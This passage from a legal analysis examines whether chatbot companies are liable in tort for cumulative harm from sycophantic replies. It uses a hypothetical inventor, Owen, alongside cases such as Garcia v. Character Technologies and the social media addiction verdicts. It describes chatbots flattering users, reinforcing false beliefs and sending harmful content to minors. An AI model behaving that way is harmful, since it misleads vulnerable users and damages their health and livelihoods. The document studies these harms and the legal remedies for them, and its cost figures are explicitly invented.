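When several defendants are liable, a court also has to decide how much each one owes. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million and assigns 70% of the responsibility to a small app company, now bankrupt, and 30% to the supplier of its model. If each defendant owes only its own share, the family gets $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $10 million from the supplier, which must then try to recover $7 million from the bankrupt app company. Many American states have restricted that rule. The prospect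 of having to pay gives a large supplier a practical reason to deny any involvement, while its ability to pay gives families a practical reason to sue it.

Hilbert considers this division one of the unsolved problems in AI law because it is hard to prove how much each company contributed. One model he proposes is the American law on cleaning up toxic sites, under which each polluter must pay unless it can show that its share was smaller. Another is the fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on every dose. About three in five of its awards are settlements, made without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for chatbots could pay Owen without anyone assigning blame among the rater, the researcher and the executive. It could also pay him sooner, since Swift reports that the Californian litigation could go on for years. But unless the fund charged riskier chatbots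 more, a careful company would pay the same levy as a careless one.

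## Can a conversation be a defective product?

A compensation fund would pay Owen without proof that the company was careless. Strict product liability would too, if he showed that the chatbot was defective and that the defect harmed him. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues for extending this law to social media and traces its reasoning to the California judge Roger Traynor. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop tool and hit the user's forehead. Traynor wrote that manufacturers should bear the costs of such injuries because injured people are powerless to protect themselves. Having to pay also gives manufacturers a reason to look for dangers in advance.

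A product can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a ladder with a missing screw. A design defect is in every unit, as when a ladder model is too narrow to stand steadily. The third kind of defect is a failure to warn.

A design-defect claim suits cumulative harm because it can target the product as a whole. A man who falls off the narrow ladder doesn't have to say which rung was dangerous. Owen's lawyers could likewise argue that the chatbot agrees too readily with everybody, and use all five weeks of replies as evidence, including those a moderator would approve. The company couldn't defend itself by showing that every reply met its rules, just as the ladder's maker couldn't by showing that every ladder matched the blueprint.

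### Three tests for a design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a construction worker was operating a loader on sloping ground when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

1. Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
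2. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

Many other states follow some version of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its test requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and to show that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

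The burden of proof could decide a close case. Under California's second test, the company would have to show that its chatbot's agreeableness was worth the risk. Under the Restatement, Owen would have to describe a better chatbot, and he would probably need an expert and internal test results that only the company has.

### What an ordinary user expects

Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, because the companies tell them so on the screen. But users probably expect these mistakes to be like a bad thermometer's, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and not to favour what they already believe. This matters because, in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot that invented facts at random misled the trusting user less often than one that flattered her.

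The company could answer that the consumer expectations test doesn't apply. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a red light, but they don't know how a wheel should hold up in a particular kind of collision, so a jury needs experts and the risk-benefit test to decide that. Few people have a settled idea of how a chatbot should respond to a theory that a user has been discussing with it for five weeks.

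Publicity also weakens the argument from expectations. The more newspapers write about flattering chatbots, the more an ordinary user expects flattery, so a chatbot could fail the test in 2024 and pass it in 2027 without becoming any safer.

The test is more promising where the company itself raised expectations. In the Garcia case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the mother's allegations as true and wrote in its *Order* (2025) that the Character.AI app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. A parent who relied on that rating would not have expected sexual conversations. But the sexual replies were unacceptable on their own, so they don't show how the test would apply to a series of acceptable ones.

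### A safer design and its cost

Owen would do better to propose a specific alternative. Suppose a second, smaller model checks the conversation every twenty replies. If the chatbot has encouraged an untested claim ten times without mentioning any evidence against it, the smaller model instructs it to suggest an independent test in its next reply. Owen would have received that suggestion in the first weeks.

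No published figure for the cost of such a redesign has come to light, so these numbers are invented. A company has 100 million users, who each receive 1,000 replies a year. That makes 50 checks per user, which cost the company $5 million a year at a tenth of a cent each. Two million users lose ten seconds each to a suggestion they didn't need, and at $20 an hour their time is worth about $110,000. With the old design, 1 user in 100,000 has a breakdown each year, or 1,000 people.

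| Share of breakdowns prevented | Number per year | Cost of preventing each one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | $10,000 |
| 5% | 50 | $102,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | $1 million |

In the first row, the old design is very hard to defend. In the last row, the jury would have to decide how much harm a breakdown does, which depends on whether it leads to a lost job or a death. So the case depends on how well the check works for people like Owen, and no one has measured that. The closest evidence is a test by Guo and colleagues, in which a monitor worked well, but the users were simulated and had forbidden goals.

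The company may add that people like being agreed with, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and that some would leave for a more flattering competitor. Users' enjoyment is a real benefit that a jury should count. But the alternative design preserves nearly all the encouragement, and the revenue from flattery would be an odd reason to keep a flattering design.

Sometimes the company has already built a safer alternative. When OpenAI withdrew its update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it restored an earlier version. For someone harmed during the few days the update was live, that earlier version was the safer design, and keeping it would have cost next to nothing. Someone harmed by GPT-4o in the preceding months has a harder argument, because the newer models that did better in tests didn't exist yet.

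In California, juries in strict liability cases can still hear about changes that a manufacturer made after the injury, under the state supreme court's ruling in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A family could therefore try to use the rules on emotional reliance that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 as evidence that a safer design was feasible earlier.

### What a warning could do

A warning would be much cheaper. It might read: "This chatbot tends to agree with you, especially in long conversations. Its agreement is not evidence that you are right." The usual notice that chatbots make mistakes doesn't cover this.

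In California, a manufacturer has to warn only about risks that it knew about or could have discovered with the science of the time. For injuries before August 2025, when OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem with long conversations, the families would have to rely on research or the company's own records to show that the risk was known or discoverable.

Plaintiffs would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. Judge Conway explained in the Garcia order that, under Florida law, a claim fails if the plaintiff never read the warning the product carried or already knew the danger. The defendants argued that Megan Garcia should have alleged that she habitually read warnings or supervised her son's use of technology. Conway found no authority for such a requirement. At that stage, it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had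 known the risks.

Sewell Setzer's parents allegedly took him to a therapist who didn't know about the app and thought social media was causing his problems. A prominent warning to parents might have led someone to ask about chatbots.

The warning is less likely to have helped Owen. On day 2 he might have taken it seriously, but by day 34 he would probably have thought it was meant for people whose motors didn't work. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the warned user spiralled less often than the trusting one but still wasn't safe. In any case, under the Restatement a manufacturer can't simply warn about a serious danger that it could reasonably have designed out.

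### Product, service or idea

None of these tests applies unless the chatbot is a product. The main obstacle to treating it as one is *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim. The court treated the paper and binding as a product but not the ideas in the book, partly because people might stop sharing ideas if they could be held liable for errors made without carelessness.

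The court made an exception for aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. Pilots use a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. The court also said that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot is software that people use as a tool, but any harm it causes them comes through sentences they read and believe, as the mushroom hunters did.

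In May 2025 Conway had to decide whether to treat Character.AI as a product. Other courts had refused to treat the content of games as a product, including in a suit by a mother who alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a court in Florida had treated the taxi app Lyft as a product. A Lyft driver had hit someone, who blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the court reasoned that this claim had nothing to do with any ideas in the app.

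Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the conversations that may have done the harm were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

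That last step is the weakest part of the order. Everything a chatbot writes depends on its design, so this reasoning could turn any complaint about content into a complaint about design. The publisher of the mushroom book won even though the book's errors were presumably possible only because nobody had checked it well enough.

The order also has limited authority, because a single trial judge made it under Florida law before anyone had presented evidence, and the case then settled. Judge Schulman, who oversees the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, doesn't have to follow it. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service has some force, since the company runs it continuously and every user gets different replies, much as an accountant's clients get different advice. But an accountant thinks about each client, whereas OpenAI trains one model and offers it to hundreds of millions of people who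 can't inspect it. That is very close to the situation for which Traynor designed strict liability. The European Union has avoided the dispute with a directive that counts software as a product.

### Is flattery part of the design?

Memory, notifications and missing age checks are fairly clearly features of an app. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it appears only in the chatbot's words.

The Garcia order gives some support for treating a chatbot's habit of agreeing as a design choice. Conway treated the characters' human mannerisms as design, including stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which the characters produce as text. If a written stutter can be a design choice, a habit of agreeing presumably can be too.

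Flattery also doesn't express any particular idea. The same chatbot might tell Owen that his motor could work and tell his sceptical brother-in-law that it couldn't, agreeing with each man's opinion. A compass whose needle pointed wherever the hiker was already walking would be defective, and nobody would need to find a particular wrong reading to show that.

The company can fairly respond that Owen's case differs from the Lyft driver's. The driver would have been just as distracted by an app in a language he couldn't read, but Owen resigned because he understood what the chatbot wrote and believed it. A jury also can't easily find that the chatbot agreed too much without deciding what it should have written instead. That decision is easy enough when a user asks about a perpetual motion machine, but it would be much harder when a user has come to believe over five weeks that God wants him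 to leave his job.

Owen's lawyers could partly avoid this problem by using a test as evidence instead of the transcript. They could put 1,000 questions to the chatbot twice, once from a user who leans toward yes and once from a user who leans toward no. If the answer changed sides with the user on 400 of them, the jury could find a defect without deciding who was right about any of the questions. The same method would work for a chatbot that states only true facts but chooses which ones to state, by counting how often its selection changes with the user. A rate like this makes flattery look much more like design than a few quoted replies do. Owen would still have to connect the rate to what happened to him.

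### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech against the government, and a court's award of damages counts as government action. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, many claims about its content will fail, even if product liability law would allow them.

The defendants in the Garcia case won part of this argument. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, even though the users weren't parties to the case. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of young men, who couldn't buy weak beer that women their age could buy.

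But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have constitutional protection. In her view, it hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" communicate ideas the way a game or a post does. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how platforms moderate posts. Barrett thought an algorithm is expressive when it carries out a person's decision to exclude a message, but had doubts about one that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

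That doubt is especially strong for sycophancy, because a flattering model tends to produce whatever the user wants to hear. It is weaker for a model whose developer has written at length about the character and values it should have, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. So a company that carefully shapes its chatbot's conduct may have a stronger free speech claim than one that doesn't.

The order did not settle the question. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free speech organisation, calls the analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism is partly fair, because if the right belongs to listeners, as Conway accepted, it isn't obvious why it should depend on whether a person chose the words. A reader can learn from an explanation of absurdism whether a person or a chatbot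 wrote it.

The company's speech argument would be strongest if Owen had received only accurate answers about inventors and patents, because a jury that awarded him damages would then be penalising true statements. A remedy that doesn't change what the chatbot says, such as a pause after an hour, would raise fewer constitutional problems than a duty to mention a second meter, though it would also help Owen less.

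### Section 230

Internet companies have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who posted it but usually not Facebook.

The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, wholly or partly, for creating or developing the information. The company's model, not another user, generated Owen's resignation letter, so the company seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it, and the protection would not apply.

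A company could object that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt shaped the reply. But a journalist also learns from other writers and answers an editor's request, and the article is still the journalist's. The objection is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. It might also partly hold for user-created characters, since the user supplies the name, description and definition. But Garcia alleged that these characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, and the company only has to be partly responsible.

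A company that uses both defences also has to be careful how it describes the replies, because it must say the words are somebody else's to benefit from Section 230, while its free speech claim is strongest if they are its own. The defendants in the Garcia case, who mostly argued about free speech and whether the app was a product, reduced this tension by relying on their users' right to listen.

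Claims about design can survive Section 230 even when other people supplied the content. The law firm Benesch cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which involved a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed crash, and a federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's duty as a product designer, not as a publisher of messages.

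### What the social media cases add

The social media lawsuits are the nearest precedent for harm that comes from a product's design and cannot be traced to a single piece of content. A teenager may watch short videos until three in the morning without seeing one that a moderator would remove.

The master complaint in the Los Angeles cases made thirteen claims, including strict liability for defective design, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In an early ruling in October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims, which she compared to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", but let the negligence claims continue. A federal judge in northern California instead considered the platforms feature by feature that year. She found that some of the alleged defects were similar enough to defects in physical objects to support a product claim.

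Kuhl later separated content from design in the negligence cases as well. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), she ruled that the companies could not be liable for allowing particular content to appear but could be liable for the platforms' own features, and she let most of the plaintiffs' experts testify.

The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned Kaley, who was 20. She said that her addiction to social media had begun in childhood and had damaged her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. YouTube argued, among other things, that it isn't a social media platform. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by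 Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her.

The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Law360 also reports that the case included a claim of failure to warn about the risks. Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

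A day before that verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. This was a civil penalty for misrepresenting how safe Meta's platforms were for children, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies’ accountability*. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay over $500 million more, as Radsch reports in *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design* (2026).

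Kaley's jury found negligence and New Mexico's found deception, so neither verdict rests on strict liability. Plaintiffs' lawyers have since asked Judge Kuhl to let a minor from Florida bring strict liability claims. She had not ruled when the Daily Journal reported the request in *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim*.

The largest sum comes from a settlement Meta reached on 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that only $12 billion of the main agreement is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends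 on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to Instagram and Facebook, which needed a court's approval. Young users get a combined limit of two hours a day, with compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, and can't access their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will review how well the changes work over five years. The settlement doesn't change infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user reaches the bottom of the page.

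These terms give plaintiffs in chatbot cases an example of an alternative design. A company will find it harder to call time limits for teenagers impractical once one of its largest competitors has agreed to them. A settlement isn't a finding that the earlier design was defective, however. A two-hour limit would have affected Adam Raine, who by his parents' account was sending ChatGPT more than 300 chats a day. It might not help a user who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes every night and becomes a little more convinced each time.

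As Bernard and Hendrix observe, many of the claims that eight states made against OpenAI in October 2026 resemble those that Meta settled. The precedent fits some chatbot features better than others. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, so the chatbot features most like it are constant availability and memory that is on by default, while flattery is the least like it. But Meta and YouTube could argue that other people had made the videos, and OpenAI can't say that about ChatGPT's replies.

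## Was the company careless if every reply met its own rules?

Kaley won her case against Meta and YouTube without proving that an app is a product, because she relied on negligence. A negligence claim is about how carefully the company behaved, so it works the same way for a product or a service. Owen would have to prove four things: that the company owed him a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused his harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides whether there was a breach.

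Owen's claim could fail early because of the kind of harm he suffered. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, or for emotional harm without physical injury, a problem that families of people who died don't have. Owen's lost salary and savings might not be enough, so his lawyers would have to emphasise his illness.

### Did the company owe him any care?

In California, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others unless a court makes an exception. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap in an apartment whose tenant knew about the crack and hadn't warned him. The California Supreme Court listed the factors that could justify an exception:

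| Factor | Long conversations with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| How foreseeable the harm was | Very, for OpenAI, after its statement of August 2025 about long conversations |
| How certain the injury is | Clear for a death, less so for dependence |
| How closely the conduct is connected to the injury | Loosely, if the user made many choices in between |
| How blameworthy the conduct was | Depends on what the company knew |
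| Whether a duty would prevent future harm | Probably, since one change can protect every user |
| The burden on the company and the community | Light for a suggestion, heavy for human monitoring |
| The cost and availability of insurance | Hard to price while nobody knows the rate of harm |

Judges weigh these factors for a whole category of conduct rather than for one plaintiff. They would therefore ask whether companies that offer chatbots for long personal conversations should be exempt from the duty to take ordinary care. Such a broad exemption seems hard to justify.

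A company would probably argue that the general rule doesn't apply. The rule covers people who create a risk, and the law rarely requires anyone to rescue a stranger from a danger they didn't create. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that the Rowland factors can limit a duty to protect someone but can't create one. A duty to protect usually requires a special relationship, such as the one between a school and its pupils. The company could say that Owen already had a faulty meter and a false belief, and that it merely failed to correct him.

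The chatbot gave encouragement for five weeks, so "bystander" is a weak description of its role. Much of the complaint does concern an omission, because the chatbot never mentioned a second meter. But we hold a driver responsible for failing to brake, even though that is also an omission.

If a court did treat the case as a failure to protect, Owen would need to show a special relationship. The usual comparison is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. Campus police detained him briefly, but nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises a serious danger of violence, or should recognise it by professional standards, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

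Tarasoff might help the estate of Suzanne Adams if her son's messages made the danger to her apparent. It helps Owen very little, because he threatened nobody. California's legislature later narrowed the rule to serious threats against identifiable victims, and in 1978 an appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a patient's parents that she might kill herself. A therapist also has professional training and a limited number of patients. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the related argument that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

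*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is a better precedent for the company. A young man died by suicide after pastors counselled him, and the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is more like a pastor than a psychiatrist. But the court also doubted that secular courts could set standards for pastoral advice, and OpenAI can't rely on that part of the reasoning. Owen's lawyers would do better to argue that the company created the risk, since that argument doesn't require a special relationship.

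### What a precaution costs

Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose with nobody on board. It says that leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is the probability of the loss. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, *P* should be the part it removes.

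In this invented example, the same user receives 1,000 replies a year and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breakdown. If a breakdown costs $500,000 in lost earnings, treatment and suffering, the expected loss from the average reply is half a cent.

Suppose an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent per reply. If it judges each reply in isolation, it might remove 5% of the risk by catching the few that plainly break a rule. That would save 0.025 cents per reply, a quarter of what the check costs. A human moderator at 50 cents a reply would be far worse. In a pure case, where no single reply breaks a rule, checking replies one at a time would save nothing, so it wouldn't be worth paying for.

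The same model could instead examine the whole conversation once every twenty replies. The table shows the result for one user over a year, including a tenth of a cent for the time users lose to unnecessary suggestions.

| Precaution | *B* | Risk removed (*P*) | *P* × *L* | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each reply alone | $1.00 | 1 in 2 million | $0.25 | No |
| Check the conversation, preventing half of breakdowns | $0.051 | 1 in 200,000 | $2.50 | Yes |
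| Check the conversation, preventing 0.5% of breakdowns | $0.051 | 1 in 20 million | $0.025 | No |

A thousand per-reply checks still cost four times what they save, just as one does, so adding up the replies doesn't by itself change the answer. A whole-conversation check does better because it runs less often and can catch a pattern that no single reply contains. With these numbers, it is worth its cost if it prevents about 1% of breakdowns. No published test shows whether a real monitor would prevent that many for people like Owen.

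The company can also say that *B* omits the encouragement other users would lose. If the average user would pay $3 a year to avoid the interruptions, *B* would be $3.05 and the company would be right to leave out the check. This is a good argument against constant interruptions, but a poor one against a single suggestion to the few users who report a remarkable discovery. A jury should consider the mildest precaution that would have worked.

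Juries don't usually hear the formula. A judge tells them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they have to put their own value on a death or a psychosis. Experiments suggest that lay people give the cost of precautions less weight than it has in the formula, and rely more on what is customary.

### Following the rules you wrote

If most chatbot makers check only single replies, that custom would help the company's defence. Judge Learned Hand considered a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed a forecast that led other tugs to take shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the two tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

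Custom is still evidence, because a precaution that every company leaves out may be too expensive or may not work. But custom doesn't settle whether a company was careful, and compliance with the company's own policy is even weaker evidence, because the company could otherwise meet the standard by writing a shorter policy. Owen's five replies would pass OpenAI's moderation filter, which shows that the company applied its filter properly, but the jury would have to decide whether a careful company would have relied on that filter alone.

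Internal rules can also count against a company. If it forbids its model to encourage emotional reliance but tests only single replies, the rule is evidence that it knew about the danger. Breaking the rule doesn't prove carelessness, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. If companies were liable for every such breach, their lawyers would advise them not to write these rules.

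A company may take on a duty by advertising a safeguard. In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc.*, a pharmacy customer had a stroke and later died by suicide, leaving a note that said the stroke was too much for him. The pharmacy had advertised a computer system that would check customers' medication for adverse reactions. The trial judge ruled that the pharmacy owed no duty, but the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the pharmacy had taken on a duty to use the system with care by advertising it, as a later opinion from the same court (2005) explains. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises alerts to parents might have to make sure that they arrive.

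The company can fairly object that it had no agreed standard to meet. Doctors have textbooks and professional bodies, but no profession has agreed on how often a chatbot may encourage an inventor before it mentions a meter. A company that allows ten encouraging replies could lose before a jury that would have allowed only eight. But the tug owners had no agreed standard for radios either, and negligence law regularly leaves such judgements to juries. The lack of a standard is a good reason to forgive a company that tested long conversations and chose a debatable limit, but a much weaker reason to forgive one that never tested them.

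### Acts too minor to sue over

Employment law already treats a series of acts as a single wrong. Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the railway company Amtrak, complained of racial jokes and epithets from managers over several years. Many of the incidents were more than 300 days old, too old for individual claims. The US Supreme Court held that the acts behind a hostile work environment form one unlawful practice, even though a single act may not be enough to sue over, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *00-1614 National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002). A court may therefore consider the whole period if at least one act falls within the deadline. The rule doesn't cover separate decisions such as a dismissal, and the law firm KMTG notes that an employee has to file a claim about each of those in time.

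The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Harassment?* (2026) describes how courts assess mistreatment as a whole. It must be severe or pervasive, so one assault can be enough, and so can milder conduct if it happens every day. Judges consider all the circumstances, including how often the mistreatment happened and whether it interfered with the person's work. The Supreme Court has said that this can't be "a mathematically precise test". The standard is hard to meet, and judges often say the law isn't a "general civility code". One court decided that Bible verses and gifts of pink nail polish to a gay employee weren't enough.

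This shows that judges can assess a pattern without finding one decisive act, but not that they would do so for Owen. A racist joke is a small wrong of the same kind as the abusive workplace it helps create, whereas an accurate answer about patents isn't wrong at all. Employees also have to show that they themselves found the workplace abusive, and Owen enjoyed his evenings. Finally, Morgan relied on a federal law against discrimination, while Owen had no comparable law that would make a month of flattery unlawful.

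### Twenty-four valid refills

Pharmacy cases are closer to Owen's because each prescription can be valid on its own. Patrick McLaughlin injured his back as a lumberjack and became addicted to the painkiller propoxyphene. In one sixty-day period in 1988, a drugstore in Indiana gave him 24 refills. At the prescribed rate, the tablets would have lasted 188 days, but he took them in 62. His wife later found him holding a shotgun to his head, but he didn't fire it.

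Justice Sullivan (1994), writing for the Indiana Supreme Court in *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin*, rejected the drugstore's argument that it had no duty to refuse valid prescriptions. If a customer goes through a dangerous drug unreasonably fast, he wrote, the pharmacist must stop refilling it until the doctor gives explicit directions. The store's computer already displayed McLaughlin's history at every visit, so the duty required little new investment. But Sullivan added that a fast refill can be sensible after surgery or before a trip, and that pharmacists "are not insurers" against addiction. The court let the case continue without deciding whether the drugstore had been careless.

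In a similar case from Tennessee, a pharmacy filled two prescriptions from the same doctor for a young boy, one for an asthma drug and one for an antibiotic. It filled both as written, but the drugs were toxic together, and the boy had seizures six days after the second prescription. The pharmacist hadn't known that the drugs interact. Judge Lewis (1990), in *Dooley v. Everett*, held that a jury should decide whether the pharmacist should have caught the interaction. An expert had testified that pharmacies should review a patient's other drugs before filling a new prescription, and that software could identify this interaction.

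Ignoring an alarm is harder to excuse than having none. *Pharmacy Law* (Fink, 2009) describes a pharmacist who ignored a computer alert when a patient asked for methadone a day after refilling another painkiller. The patient died of an overdose. The Raines' allegation about 377 flagged messages resembles this case more than it resembles the boy's case.

Other courts protect pharmacists. Kevin Curry died from a mix of drugs and alcohol two days after an Arkansas pharmacy filled several prescriptions for him. In *Kowalski v. Rose Drugs of Dardanelle, Inc* (2011), Justice Corbin wrote that the pharmacy had no duty to warn him, refuse the prescriptions or consult the doctor. Michigan also generally shields pharmacists who fill valid prescriptions correctly, although Judge Tukel suggested in 2018 that some of the reasons for this were out of date. Barclay Damon's *Pharmacists Now Have a Broader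 Duty to Take Additional Measures* (2016) describes a middle rule, under which filling a prescription accurately is enough unless a drug is "so clearly contraindicated" that ordinary prudence requires more.

Pharmacies often win in court because a doctor has already judged the risk for that patient. Nobody does that for a chatbot user, so the company can't use the pharmacies' best argument. On the other hand, overuse of a drug is easy to measure because the prescription states a rate, while no one sets a rate for how much encouragement a chatbot should give.

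Privacy is a stronger defence for a chatbot company than for a pharmacy. Some healthy users confide in a chatbot because nobody is supervising them, and a duty to search their chats for signs of illness might drive them away or make the company keep chats it would otherwise delete. But the Indiana ruling concerned records that the pharmacist already had on screen. If the chatbot already has Owen's history in memory, the company could have it use that history to suggest a second meter without any employee reading his chats. Privacy is a much better argument against requiring human reviewers or calls to relatives.

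### When small faults add up

In *Aggregation and Law*, Porat and Posner (2012) ask when courts should combine claims or acts that are too weak on their own, and they distinguish two kinds of combination.

Factual aggregation combines the probabilities of uncertain facts. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the company ignored bad test results and a 40% chance that it ignored complaints, and either would be careless. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, which exceeds the 50% threshold for a plaintiff in a civil case. Courts routinely allow this within one element of a claim. If a parked car rolls downhill, the victim needn't prove whether the driver forgot to set the brake or to leave the car in gear. But if both allegations about the company depend on whether the same manager opened her email, they are true or false together, and the chance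 stays at 40%.

Courts don't usually combine probabilities in this way for separate claims, such as a defective-product claim and a negligence claim that are each 40% likely to be true. Porat and Posner think courts generally should, except where the benefit is small or the calculation would confuse a jury. Cohen objects in *Implementing Aggregation in Law* (2013) that Porat and Posner offer no clear method for doing so.

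Normative aggregation combines acts that certainly happened but that each fall just short of being wrongful. Courts mostly refuse to do this, and Porat and Posner give a reason to agree with them in negligence cases. Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian and then the pedestrian's house, and avoiding each accident would have cost slightly more than the harm expected from it. Avoiding both would still have cost more than the total expected harm, so two acts that are almost negligent don't add up to negligence. Porat and Posner add that the answer could differ if causing harm without negligence is itself somewhat morally blameworthy.

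On the economic view, Owen's lawyers therefore can't argue that forty nearly careless replies add up to carelessness. They should instead point to one decision, such as launching the chatbot without any check on whole conversations. A jury can apply the Hand formula to that decision and treat the replies as evidence of its effects.

Porat and Posner also discuss a rule that could apply late in a conversation. Someone who injures another person without being careless must still take reasonable steps to rescue him, although a bystander need not. For example, a hunter whose shot accidentally sends a man into a pool of water must help him out. The shot alone wasn't wrongful, and failing to help wouldn't be wrongful for a stranger, but the two together are. Porat and Posner acknowledge that the rule can be explained in other ways. If the rule applies to chatbots, a company could be blameless for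 encouraging Owen for four weeks and still have to act once he writes that he hasn't slept since Sunday.

### Knowing how it ended

A jury would read Owen's transcript knowing that he resigned, which would make every earlier message look like a warning. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), people judged whether a city should pay someone to watch a bridge in winter in case of a flood. About a quarter of those judging before any flood said it should, but more than half of those told that a flood had happened called the city negligent for not doing it. The company could also say that it saw thousands of similar conversations in which nobody came to harm. On day 17, Owen's chat looked just like Maya's, and she borrowed a meter the next morning.

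A court could test this defence by having experts cut Owen's transcript off at day 20, mix it with 99 harmless ones and ask reviewers which user was in danger. If the reviewers couldn't pick him out, the company wasn't careless to miss him at that point. It might still have been careless not to have the chatbot suggest that every inventor with a surprising result check it with a second meter, because that precaution doesn't require predicting which of them will resign.

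## How can causation be proved when no single message did the damage?

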